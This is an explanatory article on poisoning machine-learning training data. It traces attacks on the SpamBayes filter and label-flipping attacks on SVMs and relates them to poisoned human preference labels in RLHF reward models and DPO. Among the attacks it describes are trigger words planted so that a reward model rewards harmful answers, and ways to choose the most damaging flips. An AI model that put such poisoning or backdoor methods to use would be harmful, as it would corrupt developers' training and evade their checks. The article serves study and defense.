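# Poisoned labels: from attacks on spam filters to attacks on human preference data

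## How do spam filters and language models learn from labels?

Poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker changes some of the examples, the system's owner trains on them as usual, and the finished model does something the attacker wanted. Much of the early research concerned spam filters, which are vulnerable because they learn from mail and anyone can send mail. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now have a comparable vulnerability. Their developers pay people to compare answers to the same request, then train the model on the choices, so anyone who supplies some of those choices has some influence over the model.

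Spam filters and language models both learn from labelled examples. A filter's examples are emails labelled as spam or ham (legitimate mail). A language model's examples are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label marking one answer as better.

### A filter that retrains every week

SpamBayes, a free spam filter from the 2000s, is a simple example of the older kind of learning. It splits each message into tokens, which are roughly words, and counts how often each token has appeared in spam and in ham (legitimate email). SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) gives an example in which a message containing "Viagra" has a 98% chance of being spam. The filter combines the evidence from a new message's tokens into one score, which it uses to classify the message as spam, ham or unsure. Before any training, it classifies every message as unsure.

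*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an organisation that runs all its users' mail through SpamBayes and trains the filter on everyone's messages. The organisation retrains it periodically, for instance every week, because both spam and legitimate mail keep changing. Each message in the new training set needs a label, which can come from several places.

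The obvious source of labels for a spam filter is its user. SpamBayes has a web page that lists recent mail with boxes for spam and ham, and its Outlook version has buttons for deleting a message as spam or recovering it. But users may do less of the judging than this suggests, because the boxes on the web page are ticked in advance according to the filter's guess, and a user in a hurry will probably leave most of them unchanged.

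A filter can also train on its own classifications, which is called self-training. SpamAssassin, another open-source filter, adds up points from many separate tests. By default, its learning component automatically trains on messages that score above 12.0 as spam and those that score below 0.1 as ham. This total excludes the learning component's own points, which matters because a learner trained on its own classifications would tend to reinforce them. SpamAssassin also requires at least 3 points from the header and 3 from the body before it learns a message as spam.

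The owner can instead train the filter only on its mistakes. The SpamBayes developers suggest starting with 10 to 20 messages of each kind, then training only on errors and messages the filter marked unsure. SpamAssassin has a similar optional setting, which limits automatic learning to messages whose automatically assigned label differs from the learned component's judgment.

None of these methods keeps an attacker out. Nelson and colleagues point out that if the victim retrains on all mail, the attacker can use any message. If the victim labels by hand, the attack messages enter the training set correctly labeled as spam. Training only on mistakes is harder to exploit because the attacker needs messages that the current filter gets wrong, but they think an attacker may manage this. They don't list self-training, but SpamAssassin's thresholds suggest that a message that triggers enough of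 the fixed tests would enter the training set as spam without anyone looking at it.

They assume that the attacker controls some of the training data, which they call the contamination assumption. They restrict this control in two ways. The attacker can write any message body but not the headers, and attack mail always enters training labeled as spam. They think a real attacker might escape the label restriction, which is a handicap because attack messages labeled as ham could teach the filter to let spam into the inbox.

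### One preference pair on its way into a language model

After its main training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model that was given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods that turn such a model into an assistant. The standard version has three steps and follows the pattern OpenAI set with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

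The process begins with supervised fine-tuning, further training on good examples. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whose work included writing example answers to prompts. The model learned to imitate these answers from a fine-tuning set of about 13,000 prompts.

The next step is to collect comparisons. In an example from Lambert, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One reply tells them to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other says that this sounds stressful, suggests a single practice run and recommends rest. An annotator reads both and picks the warmer one. The prompt, the two replies and the annotator's choice make up one preference pair. To speed up the work, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine replies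 to a prompt at once. A single ranking of nine replies yields 36 labelled pairs.

The pair now goes into the training of a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs one number instead of text. The annotator never supplied a number, only a choice, and the Bradley–Terry model bridges the gap. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B, for a prompt x, depends only on the difference between their scores r:

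P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

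loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the reward model already scores the warm answer two points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13 and training changes the scores only slightly. If it scores the warm answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order. The formula includes no check on the annotator's honesty, so if the annotator had lied and swapped "chosen" and "rejected", training would push the scores the wrong way. Only the difference between the scores affects the loss, so adding ten points to every answer leaves it unchanged.

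In the last step the language model trains against the reward model. It receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this process would drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the aim is to maximise

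average r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here y is an answer, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. The number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. An answer that has become twice as likely as it was under the starting model receives a penalty of about 0.69β. The penalty is meant to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are accurate.

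The pair about the nervous speaker is not used directly in this last step. OpenAI ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The annotator's choice, honest or not, affects the language model only through the reward model's scores. A poisoned pair therefore has to change the reward model in one stage of training before it can change the language model in the next.

Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the same scores. The developer samples N answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score, and often fine-tunes the language model on the kept answers. Lambert calls the version with fine-tuning rejection sampling and describes it as the most basic RLHF technique. Without fine-tuning, best-of-N needs no explicit penalty to keep the model close to its original behavior, because every candidate is an answer the model already produces.

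Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution: the ideal model takes each answer's starting probability, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, that solution expresses the reward of an answer as β · log(π/π₀), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss written entirely in the language model's own probabilities:

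DPO loss = −log σ( β · log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

A language model can be trained on human preference labels without a separate scoring model or reinforcement learning. This training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, so a false label affects the language model directly.

Preference training is now one of several stages that follow a model's main training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last of these suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, and it doesn't use annotators' choices. Those choices shape style, tone and other qualities that are hard to write a test for, and developers have also used them to make models helpful and harmless.

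### What the attacker can change

Data injection and label flipping are different ways to poison data, though people often use "poisoned labels" to mean poisoned data of any sort. Data injection adds new examples whose content and labels the attacker chooses. A label flip reverses the label of an existing example without changing its content.

The attacks on SpamBayes are a limited form of data injection, in which the attacker writes the message but the victim labels it as spam. An administrator who rechecked every label would find them all correct, because the harm comes from the words in the messages. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers an annotator who cannot change the prompt or the answers and can only misreport which answer is better. Reading every answer in that dataset would therefore turn up no planted text.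 Stronger attackers can also insert or replace whole preference pairs, which is data injection too.

A trigger is a string that switches on behaviour planted by poisoning. An attacker might arrange the data so that a reward model gives harmful answers high scores only when the prompt contains a particular unusual word. The scores look normal on prompts without that word, and so do the results of ordinary tests.

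The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker controls or has altered. When Nelson and colleagues put 101 attack messages into a training set of 10,000, the rate was about 1%. In preference data, each example is a pair of answers, so an annotator who corrupts one ranking of nine answers may have corrupted 36 examples.

Researchers still classify attacks by what they do, using a scheme from the University of California, Berkeley. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest version, which has three independent axes. The first is whether the attacker influences training (a causative attack) or only probes a finished system (an exploratory attack). The second is which error the attacker wants, either false negatives, where bad things get through (an integrity violation), or false positives, where the system blocks good things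 (an availability violation). The third ranges from targeted to indiscriminate attacks.

In one example of a causative integrity attack, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two messages apart. If it learns the harmless one as ham, the advertisement is more likely to get through later.

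The scheme needs slight changes to apply to preferences, since a reward model scores answers but doesn't block them. A false negative becomes a high score for an answer that deserved a low one, and a false positive becomes a low score for an answer that deserved a high one.

| Axis | Type | Spam example | Preference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative | A sender plants words in mail that the filter will train on | An annotator reverses labels before the reward model trains |
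| Influence | Exploratory | A spammer replaces familiar spam words with rarer synonyms | A user rewords a harmful request until the finished model complies |
| Error | Integrity (false negatives) | The watch advertisement reaches the inbox | Harmful answers get high scores |
| Error | Availability (false positives) | Ordinary mail lands in the spam folder | Harmless answers get low scores, and the model learns to refuse ordinary requests |
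| Specificity | Targeted | A contractor gets a rival's bid blocked | Answers that praise one company score higher |
| Specificity | Indiscriminate | So much ham disappears that the user turns the filter off | Scores become unreliable on every subject |

According to Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns*, causative attacks are now usually called poisoning and exploratory ones evasion, and later versions of the scheme add privacy violations. Triggers are harder to place in this scheme. A planted word that makes a model comply with any harmful request works only when the word is present but permits a very broad range of requests, so it sits at both ends of the last axis. Barreno and colleagues did allow that each axis is a spectrum.

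### Mail has a right label more often than preferences do

The comparison between the two systems has a weak point, because someone who receives an email can usually say whether it is spam, and the answer is more than a matter of taste. The organisers of the TREC evaluations, a series of public tests of spam filters, worked from a definition of spam as unsolicited, unwanted mail sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship to the recipient (reproduced in Cormack and Kołcz, 2009, *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*). It is usually clear whether a message fits this definition.

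People make mistakes when they label mail. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *SpamOrHam*, invited the public to vote on the 92,189 messages of a TREC collection, and early votes matched the official label on about 92% of the messages voted on. Some voters took a fraudulent PayPal message for a real one, and others called an airline's legitimate marketing spam. Cormack and Kołcz put the error rate of the SpamOrHam labels at 6.7%, within a general range of 3% to 7% for people who sort mail on request. The voters probably did worse because they were judging strangers' mail, and only the recipient knows whether he signed up for the airline's offers. Users can also reasonably disagree about whether a message is spam. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) studies such messages and concludes that even an optimal filter will do badly on them unless it takes the individual user into account.

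The grey area is much larger for preferences than for spam. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's trained annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, where random choices between two responses would agree 50% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with an error rate for sorting mail, because either annotator could be wrong when two disagree. If every pair had a right answer and annotators erred independently and equally often, each would have to be wrong about 16% of the time to produce that much disagreement, more than twice the rate of the worst mail-sorters.

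Some pairs of answers probably have no right choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports on ten people who judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where they had first called one answer slightly better. The sample is tiny, but differences in values between people can't easily explain those reversals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations record no underlying preference, while *Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses that disagreement can come from ambiguity or from real differences in values.

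Some disagreement between labelers goes away with effort. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have uncovered errors, or some researchers may have given in to others. Either way, an annotation project that collects one quick choice per pair gets the lower rates of agreement, and a few percent of deliberately reversed labels can look like ordinary disagreement.

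## How did dictionary and focused attacks break SpamBayes?

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes in two ways. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, and a filter that trains on it starts to block legitimate mail of all kinds. In the focused attack, the spam contains words that the attacker expects in a particular message, such as a competitor's bid, and the filter blocks that message. Both attacks exploit the way SpamBayes turns word counts into scores, and neither needs a bug in the program.

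### From word counts to a message score

SpamBayes records whether a token occurs in a message, but not how often. For each token it compares two shares:

raw score = (share of spam with the token) / (share of spam with the token + share of ham with the token)

A token that occurs in 1% of the training spam and 10% of the training ham gets a score of 1/11, or about 0.09. Scores near 0 indicate ham, and scores near 1 indicate spam.

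Raw scores are unreliable for rare tokens. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, his doctoral dissertation, gives the example of "floccinaucinihilipilification". If the word turns up in one spam message and no ham, its raw score is 1, and it would dominate the score of any later email that used it, although a single occurrence may mean nothing. SpamBayes therefore pulls every score towards a neutral value x with strength s:

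q = (s · x + n · raw score) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the token. With the default values Nelson gives, x = 0.5 and s = 1, the long word scores 0.75 after one appearance in spam, and a token that appears in no training message scores 0.5. Smoothing also prevents any token from scoring exactly 0. Without it, a spammer could get any message through by including a token found only in ham, because the message score depends on the product of the token scores.

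To score a new message, SpamBayes uses at most 150 of its tokens. It takes the ones whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines them by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests. With k tokens in use, the calculation is:

S = 1 − F( −2 · Σ ln q )

H = 1 − F( −2 · Σ ln(1 − q) )

message score = (1 + S − H) / 2

F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. S is the chance that k numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 would have a smaller product than the k token scores. If the token scores are all close to 1, almost any random draw has a smaller product, so S is close to 1. H is the same measure for ham. The message score equals the token's score when there is only one token, and it moves quickly towards 0 or 1 as more tokens agree.

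SpamBayes labels a message ham if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and unsure if it scores in between. Nelson and colleagues treat a legitimate message marked unsure as nearly as bad as one marked spam. If unsure mail goes to a separate folder, the user has to search it for legitimate messages, and if it stays in the inbox, so does the spam among it.

### A hundred messages against a rare word

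Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. An attacker then sends 101 messages that all contain the same long list of words, and the filter trains on them as spam. Before the attack, "meeting" had appeared in 500 ham and 50 spam messages. A client's surname had appeared in 5 ham messages and no spam, and the name of a new product had not appeared at all.

| Word | Ham messages with it | Spam messages with it | Raw score before and after | Smoothed score before and after |
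|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Meeting" | 500 | 50, then 151 | 0.09, then 0.23 | 0.09, then 0.23 |
| Client's surname | 5 | 0, then 101 | 0, then 0.95 | 0.08, then 0.95 |
| New product's name | 0 | 0, then 101 | none, then 1 | 0.5, then 0.995 |

Before the attack, "meeting" and the surname were almost equally strong evidence of ham. Their smoothed scores differed by only 0.01, although the score for "meeting" was based on 550 messages and the surname's on five. Smoothing with a strength of 1 limits the effect of one or two messages, but five are enough to move a score most of the way from 0.5 to 0. The filter then gives the surname's score as much weight as the score for "meeting".

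Six attack messages would have been enough to raise the surname's raw score above 0.5, while "meeting" would have needed 501. The attacker wrote only 1% of the training messages but 101 of the 106 that contained the surname. A small share of the data can determine what a model learns about a rare feature, because the attacker has to outweigh only the other examples that contain it.

The attack's effect on a whole email depends on the email's mix of common and rare words. A legitimate message might have ten telling tokens, some common, with the same counts as "meeting", and the rest rare, with the same counts as the surname. Before the attack, it scores below 0.001 whatever the mix. After the attack, a message with ten common words scores about 0.04 and remains ham. With five common and five rare words it scores 0.86, which is unsure, and with four common and six rare words it scores 0.94,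 which is spam.

Nelson points out that any given rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message, which limits its use to an attacker. But ordinary email is full of names, products and jargon, and an attacker who can't predict which will appear can include as many as possible.

### Why extra words almost never hurt the attacker

Nelson and colleagues state the attacker's problem formally. Let p give each word's probability of appearing in the next legitimate message m. The attacker wants the attack message a that maximises the average score of m after the filter has trained on a:

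maximise over a: average of score(m, after training on a), with m drawn from p

Their solution rests on two observations. First, SpamBayes counts each token separately, so for a given number of attack messages, adding a word to them changes only that word's score. Second, the message score never falls when a token score rises. Adding a word can therefore help the attacker and cannot hurt, so there is no reason to leave any word out.

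The dictionary attack and the focused attack use the same strategy with different knowledge of the next message. An attacker who knows nothing about it should include every possible token, which a dictionary approximates in practice. If the attacker knows the message exactly, its own words are enough, since other words don't affect its score. Most real attackers would have partial knowledge, such as the jargon of the victim's trade.

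Nelson shows in an appendix to the dissertation that the second observation is not quite right, because the filter ignores tokens with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose the filter uses four tokens from a message, three that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.35. The message score is about 0.025. If an attack raises the fourth token's score to 0.5, the filter ignores that token and the message score drops to 0.018, so the message looks slightly more legitimate even though one of its tokens looks more like spam. This cannot happen in a message with more than 150 tokens outside the ignored band, because another token replaces the one that drops out.

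A second exception involves the token scores. SpamBayes scores a token using the shares of spam and ham that contain it, which amounts to assuming that spam and ham are equally common. When spam far outnumbers ham, a token can score lower if the attacker includes it than if they leave it out. With the default settings, this requires more than seven times as much spam as ham even for a single attack message, and larger attacks require a greater imbalance. None of Nelson's experiments came near that ratio.

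So extra words almost never hurt the attacker, and the exceptions are hard to exploit or avoid. Finding the best list of words would require searching through combinations with exact knowledge of future mail, which Nelson considers infeasible for a real attacker. Leaving a word out also hurts the attacker slightly, because the attack messages increase the total amount of spam and so lower the word's score. If the 101 messages had not contained "meeting", the word's raw score would have fallen from 0.091 to 0.089.

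### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues ran their experiments on the TREC 2005 collection, which volunteers later judged in *SpamOrHam*. It combines real mail from the energy company Enron with added spam, for a total of 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages. The researchers drew inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and divided each into ten parts. They trained the filter on nine parts plus the attack messages, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

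They tried three word lists. The first was the Aspell spelling checker's dictionary, which has 98,568 words. The second was the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. The third, which they call the optimal attack, simulates a message containing every possible token. Nobody could send such a message, but it shows the most the method can do.

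With 101 attack messages, 1% of the original inbox, the Usenet attack made the filter misclassify 36% of ham. Nelson's dissertation repeats the experiment with a shorter Usenet list added and gives these rates, in which ham marked unsure counts as misclassified:

| Word list | Words in each attack message | Ham misclassified at 1% control |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Every possible token | 96% |
| Usenet, long list | 90,000 | 37% |
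| Usenet, short list | 25,000 | 19% |
| Aspell | 98,568 | 18% |

The short Usenet list did as much damage as a dictionary four times its size. A word in the attack message helps the attacker only if the victim's correspondents also use it. Their emails contain slang and misspellings that a spelling checker's dictionary leaves out. The Aspell dictionary shared about 16,100 tokens with the TREC mail, while the long Usenet list shared about 26,600. An attacker therefore gains more from a sample of ordinary writing than from a bigger dictionary.

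At this point, the researchers argue, most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter. That would suit a spammer, because a user who turns the filter off sees every advertisement. In separate tests on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, SpamBayes caught 80% of spam before any attack and 99% after the Usenet attack, again at 1% control. After the attack, it also marked 24% of ham as spam and another 29% as unsure. An owner who checked only how much spam reached the inbox would think the filter had improved.

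Those smaller inboxes lost a larger share of their ham than the large ones, 53% against 37% for the Usenet attack. Nelson reports that the size of the training set made little difference, but he compared sets of 2,000 and 10,000 messages. That finding may not hold for a personal filter trained on a few hundred messages of each kind, though the tests on small and large inboxes also differed in other ways.

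Nelson and colleagues caution that the 1% figure counts messages, and the attack messages are very large. At 204 attack messages, about 2% of the inbox, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined, and the Aspell attack contained 7 times as many. At 1%, the Usenet attack would still have supplied about three quarters of all the tokens in the training set. So although an attacker can ruin the filter with 1% of the messages, this doesn't show that 1% of the information is enough.

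Limiting message size makes the attacker send far more mail but doesn't stop the attack. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list that drew the developers' attention to the work, suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message. Mason also thought it might be worth implementing Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), one of two defences the researchers had proposed, the other being thresholds that adjust to the data. Nelson agrees that long messages are unusual, since fewer than 1% of the ham in the TREC collection had more than 5,000 tokens, though the collection had lost many of its attachments. But the attacker can split the dictionary across several messages. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, one copy of the long Usenet list takes 18 messages, so 101 copies take 1,818, or about 15% of the enlarged training set.

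It is uncertain whether spammers ever did this on purpose. The idea was circulating before 2008. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reports a claim by the email security company Postini that legitimate-looking words in spam could cause false positives once users had corrected the filter's mistakes. Mason wrote that the dictionary attack closely resembled one in a 2004 technical report and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. Nelson is more suspicious. He reproduces messages that colleagues received between 2006 and 2010, which are strings of unrelated words that advertise nothing. One from July 2007 begins "brocade crown bethought chimney". He adds that too few of these messages arrived to poison a large commercial service. They could also have been failed attempts to get past a filter, so they are weak evidence of deliberate poisoning.

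Other filters use the same learning method, including BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin. In *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Barreno (2008) expects the attacks to work on them too, but notes that the overall effect on SpamAssassin may be small because it combines the learner with many other tests.

### The focused attack

The focused attack needs much shorter messages, because the attacker wants to block only one email. A contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. If bids follow a common template, the attacker can copy that too. A general dictionary would miss many of these words. Many will also be rare in the customer's earlier mail, so a few spam messages can change their scores a lot.

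An attacker will rarely know the whole text of the target email, so Nelson and colleagues varied how much of it the attacker could guess. They picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and used clean inboxes of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. For each target, they made attack messages by guessing each of its tokens with a fixed probability, and gave each message the header of a real spam email. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each token, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets. In another test, they fixed that chance at 50% and varied the number of attack messages. With 100 messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

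The paper describes the 300 attack messages as 16% of the original training set, but the set had 5,000 messages, so 300 is 6%. Barreno's thesis repeats the 16% for an inbox of 10,000, where 300 messages would be 3%. Nelson's dissertation omits the percentage. If the count of 300 is right, the attacker needed to control a much smaller share of the training data than the paper suggests.

The attack looked considerably stronger in later experiments. Nelson gave the attacker a fixed share of each target's tokens, so the share no longer varied by chance, and chose only targets with more than 100 tokens. He also switched to inboxes of 10,000 messages and averaged over 200 trials. An attacker who knew half the tokens needed only 101 attack messages, 1% of the inbox, to get the target marked as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time. Barreno reports a rate of nearly 100% for 100 attack messages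 in an inbox of 5,000, compared with 32% in the original paper for the same setting.

Nelson considers the later results more accurate. They are less noisy, but the new targets were all fairly long, and a short email gives the attacker fewer words to use. The 32% may be more accurate for a random email from the collection, and the higher rates for a document such as a bid.

The attack can also succeed with very few messages. In Nelson's inboxes of about 1,000 messages, 1% control means roughly ten attack emails. An attacker who knew 10% of the target's tokens changed the classification of 22% of targets, all to unsure. An attacker who knew 30% changed the classification of 70% of targets, still mostly to unsure. An attacker who knew 90% changed the classification of every target, and the filter marked 79% of targets as spam.

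The attack works well even when the attacker knows only part of the target email, because the scores of guessed tokens usually rise a great deal and the others fall only slightly. The researchers saw this pattern when they plotted the score of every token in three of the target emails before and after the attack. The rule about 150 tokens probably helps the attacker too. In a long email, a guessed token with a new score of 0.95 is further from 0.5 than an ordinary ham word with a score of 0.2, so it can push that word out of the calculation.

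### The labels were correct

Both attacks inject data without flipping any labels. The victim correctly labels the attack messages as spam, so a careful user helps the attacker as much as a careless one does. According to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a later book chapter on the same work, an uninformed user would probably recognise the messages as spam.

The attack emails were malicious and correctly labeled as spam, but later work sometimes gets this wrong. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), a paper about learning from false labels, traces label-flipping attacks back to the Berkeley research on spam and says that this research gave benign emails spam labels. *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009) adds a third attack, in which labels do matter. The attack gets spam into the inbox, and it works best when the user accepts the attacker's mail as ham.

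In the example with 5,000 messages of each kind, suppose the attacker could not write any mail but could reverse the labels of 101 ham messages chosen at random. About ten of them would contain "meeting", and its raw score would rise from 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.23 under the dictionary attack. The client's surname occurs in only five ham messages, so probably none of the 101 would contain it and its score would stay at 0. Random flips are weak here because each one affects only the words in that message, while a dictionary attacker can put every word in all 101.

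An attacker who chose which labels to flip could do better without sending any new mail. Flipping the labels of the five messages that contain the surname would raise its raw score from 0 to 1. The same five flips would hardly change the score of "meeting", even if all five messages contained it.

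## Who controls the labels, and what can they do with them?

The dictionary and focused attacks work when the attack mail is correctly labeled as spam, but Nelson and colleagues expected attack mail labeled as ham to be more powerful. Nelson later tested this idea with messages he called pseudospam.

### Attack mail that the victim trains as ham

A pseudospam message has the header of a spam email and a harmless body, which the attacker can copy from a newspaper article, a book or somebody's legitimate mail. It advertises nothing, so a user may file it as ham, or may leave it in the inbox and retrain the filter without correcting its mistake. SpamBayes uses tokens from both headers and bodies, so each message trained as ham lowers the spam scores of the tokens in the spammer's header. A later advertisement with a similar header is then more likely to get through.

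To test the attack, Nelson picked a spam header at random, attached it to ham emails and trained the filter on them as ham. Before the attack, SpamBayes misclassified about 10% of the spam with this header, including messages it marked unsure. When the attack emails made up 1% of the training set, it misclassified more than 80%. The dissertation describes that 1% as a few hundred emails, but 1% of a 10,000-message inbox is about 100, so one of the two figures is wrong.

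The attack hardly affected other mail, because other spam did not share the header. An owner who tracked the filter's overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack. The shared header also made the attack easier, so a spammer who had to keep changing servers and addresses would presumably have less success.

This attack's weakness is that the victim still chooses the label. Nelson concedes that users have no reason to train on arbitrary messages as ham, and he finds the scenario less compelling than the dictionary and focused attacks. He also tested what happens when the user labels the messages as spam. The filter then misclassified up to nearly 15% of ordinary spam, possibly because extra spam without the usual spam words slightly lowers those words' scores.

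An attacker can poison a filter that trains on its own classifications without relying on a careless user. SpamAssassin, for example, might automatically learn a bland message as ham if its fixed tests find nothing wrong with the header.

False ham labels are much less useful to an attacker who wants to block legitimate mail, because training a message as ham lowers the scores of its words, and the attacker needs to raise them. Barreno and colleagues thought false ham labels would make it easier to get spam through but would add little to the dictionary and focused attacks.

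### Spammers who report spam as "not spam"

Large email services collect labels from their users, and a spammer can become a user by opening accounts. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

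These campaigns are closer to label flipping than pseudospam is, because the attacker can leave the spam unchanged and supply the false label directly instead of hoping that the victim will mislabel it. The attacker needs many accounts that the service treats as genuine. Bursztein describes the campaigns as attempts, so they are good evidence that spammers try to poison labels but weaker evidence that they succeed.

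### Searching for the most damaging flips

An attacker who can reverse only a limited number of labels must choose which ones to reverse. Researchers first studied this choice on support vector machines (SVMs), a standard classifier before deep learning. An SVM gives each example x a score f(x) and predicts one of two classes, +1 or −1, from the sign of the score. With a linear kernel, the boundary between the classes is a straight line or flat surface. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel allows curved boundaries.

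During training, an example with label y contributes a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − y · f(x))

Training minimises the total loss plus a penalty that favours a wide gap between the classes. Suppose an example has the label +1 and a score of 3, which puts it far on the correct side of the boundary. Its loss is 0, and flipping its label raises the loss to 4. If its score were 0.1, close to the boundary, the flip would raise the loss only from 0.9 to 1.1. Flipping the label of the clear example therefore affects the boundary much more.

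Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, studied flips of this kind and proposed a correction to make SVMs more robust. The following year, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote out the attacker's problem in full. Let z be 1 for each label the attacker flips and 0 for the others, and let C be the number of flips the attacker can afford:

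maximise over z: total loss on the test set, after training on the flipped labels

subject to: z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ ≤ C

Finding the most damaging set of labels to flip is hard because the attacker has to retrain the classifier to learn the effect of each set. The flips also interact, so a flip that looks harmless by itself may do a lot of damage combined with others. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues tried to check them all on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month.

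The ALFA shortcut looks for false labels that disagree strongly with the original classifier but that a retrained classifier could fit well. The SVM can fit all these labels together by moving its boundary, and it then misclassifies many examples that it used to get right.

ALFA starts with two copies of every example, one with the true label and one with the false label, and gives each copy a weight between 0 and 1. It then alternates between training an SVM on the weighted copies and moving weight towards the false copies that the new SVM fits much better than the original did. The process usually settles after five to ten rounds, and the attacker flips the labels whose false copies have the most weight. With 300 examples this takes about three seconds.

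The researchers compared ALFA with three simpler strategies. The first flips labels at random. The second flips the labels of the examples nearest the boundary, which imitates a careless labeller who gets difficult cases wrong. The third flips the labels of the examples furthest from the boundary, which imitates a malicious labeller who lies about easy cases.

"Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines" tested its attack, ALFA, on artificial data by flipping 20 of 100 training labels. A linear SVM's error rate was 1.8% before the attack, 1.9% after random flips, 9.5% after flipping the examples furthest from the decision boundary, and 21.8% after ALFA. With an RBF kernel and a curved pattern, random flips raised the error rate from 5.1% to 9.4%, despite the paper's conclusion that they hardly change it, and ALFA raised it to 40.8%.

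They also used ten real data sets and measured how many labels each strategy had to flip before the SVM reached 50% error. The two classes were equally common in the test data, so at that point the classifier was no better than guessing. Averaging their results over the ten data sets, with 200 training examples in each, gives these shares:

| Kernel | Random flips | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
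|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42% | 71% | 28% | 27% |
| RBF | 27% | 63% | 17% | 11% |

An attacker had to flip far more labels on difficult cases, those near the boundary, than labels chosen at random to ruin the classifier. Flipping labels on easy cases was much more effective than flipping them at random.

With a linear kernel, ALFA's search did almost no better than furthest-first, the simple strategy of flipping the labels of the easiest cases. Xiao and colleagues say that ALFA needed fewer flips than the other strategies with both kernels, but furthest-first beat it on four of the ten data sets with the linear kernel. ALFA's advantage was clear only with the RBF kernel. An attacker who can recognise easy cases may therefore do well without any optimisation.

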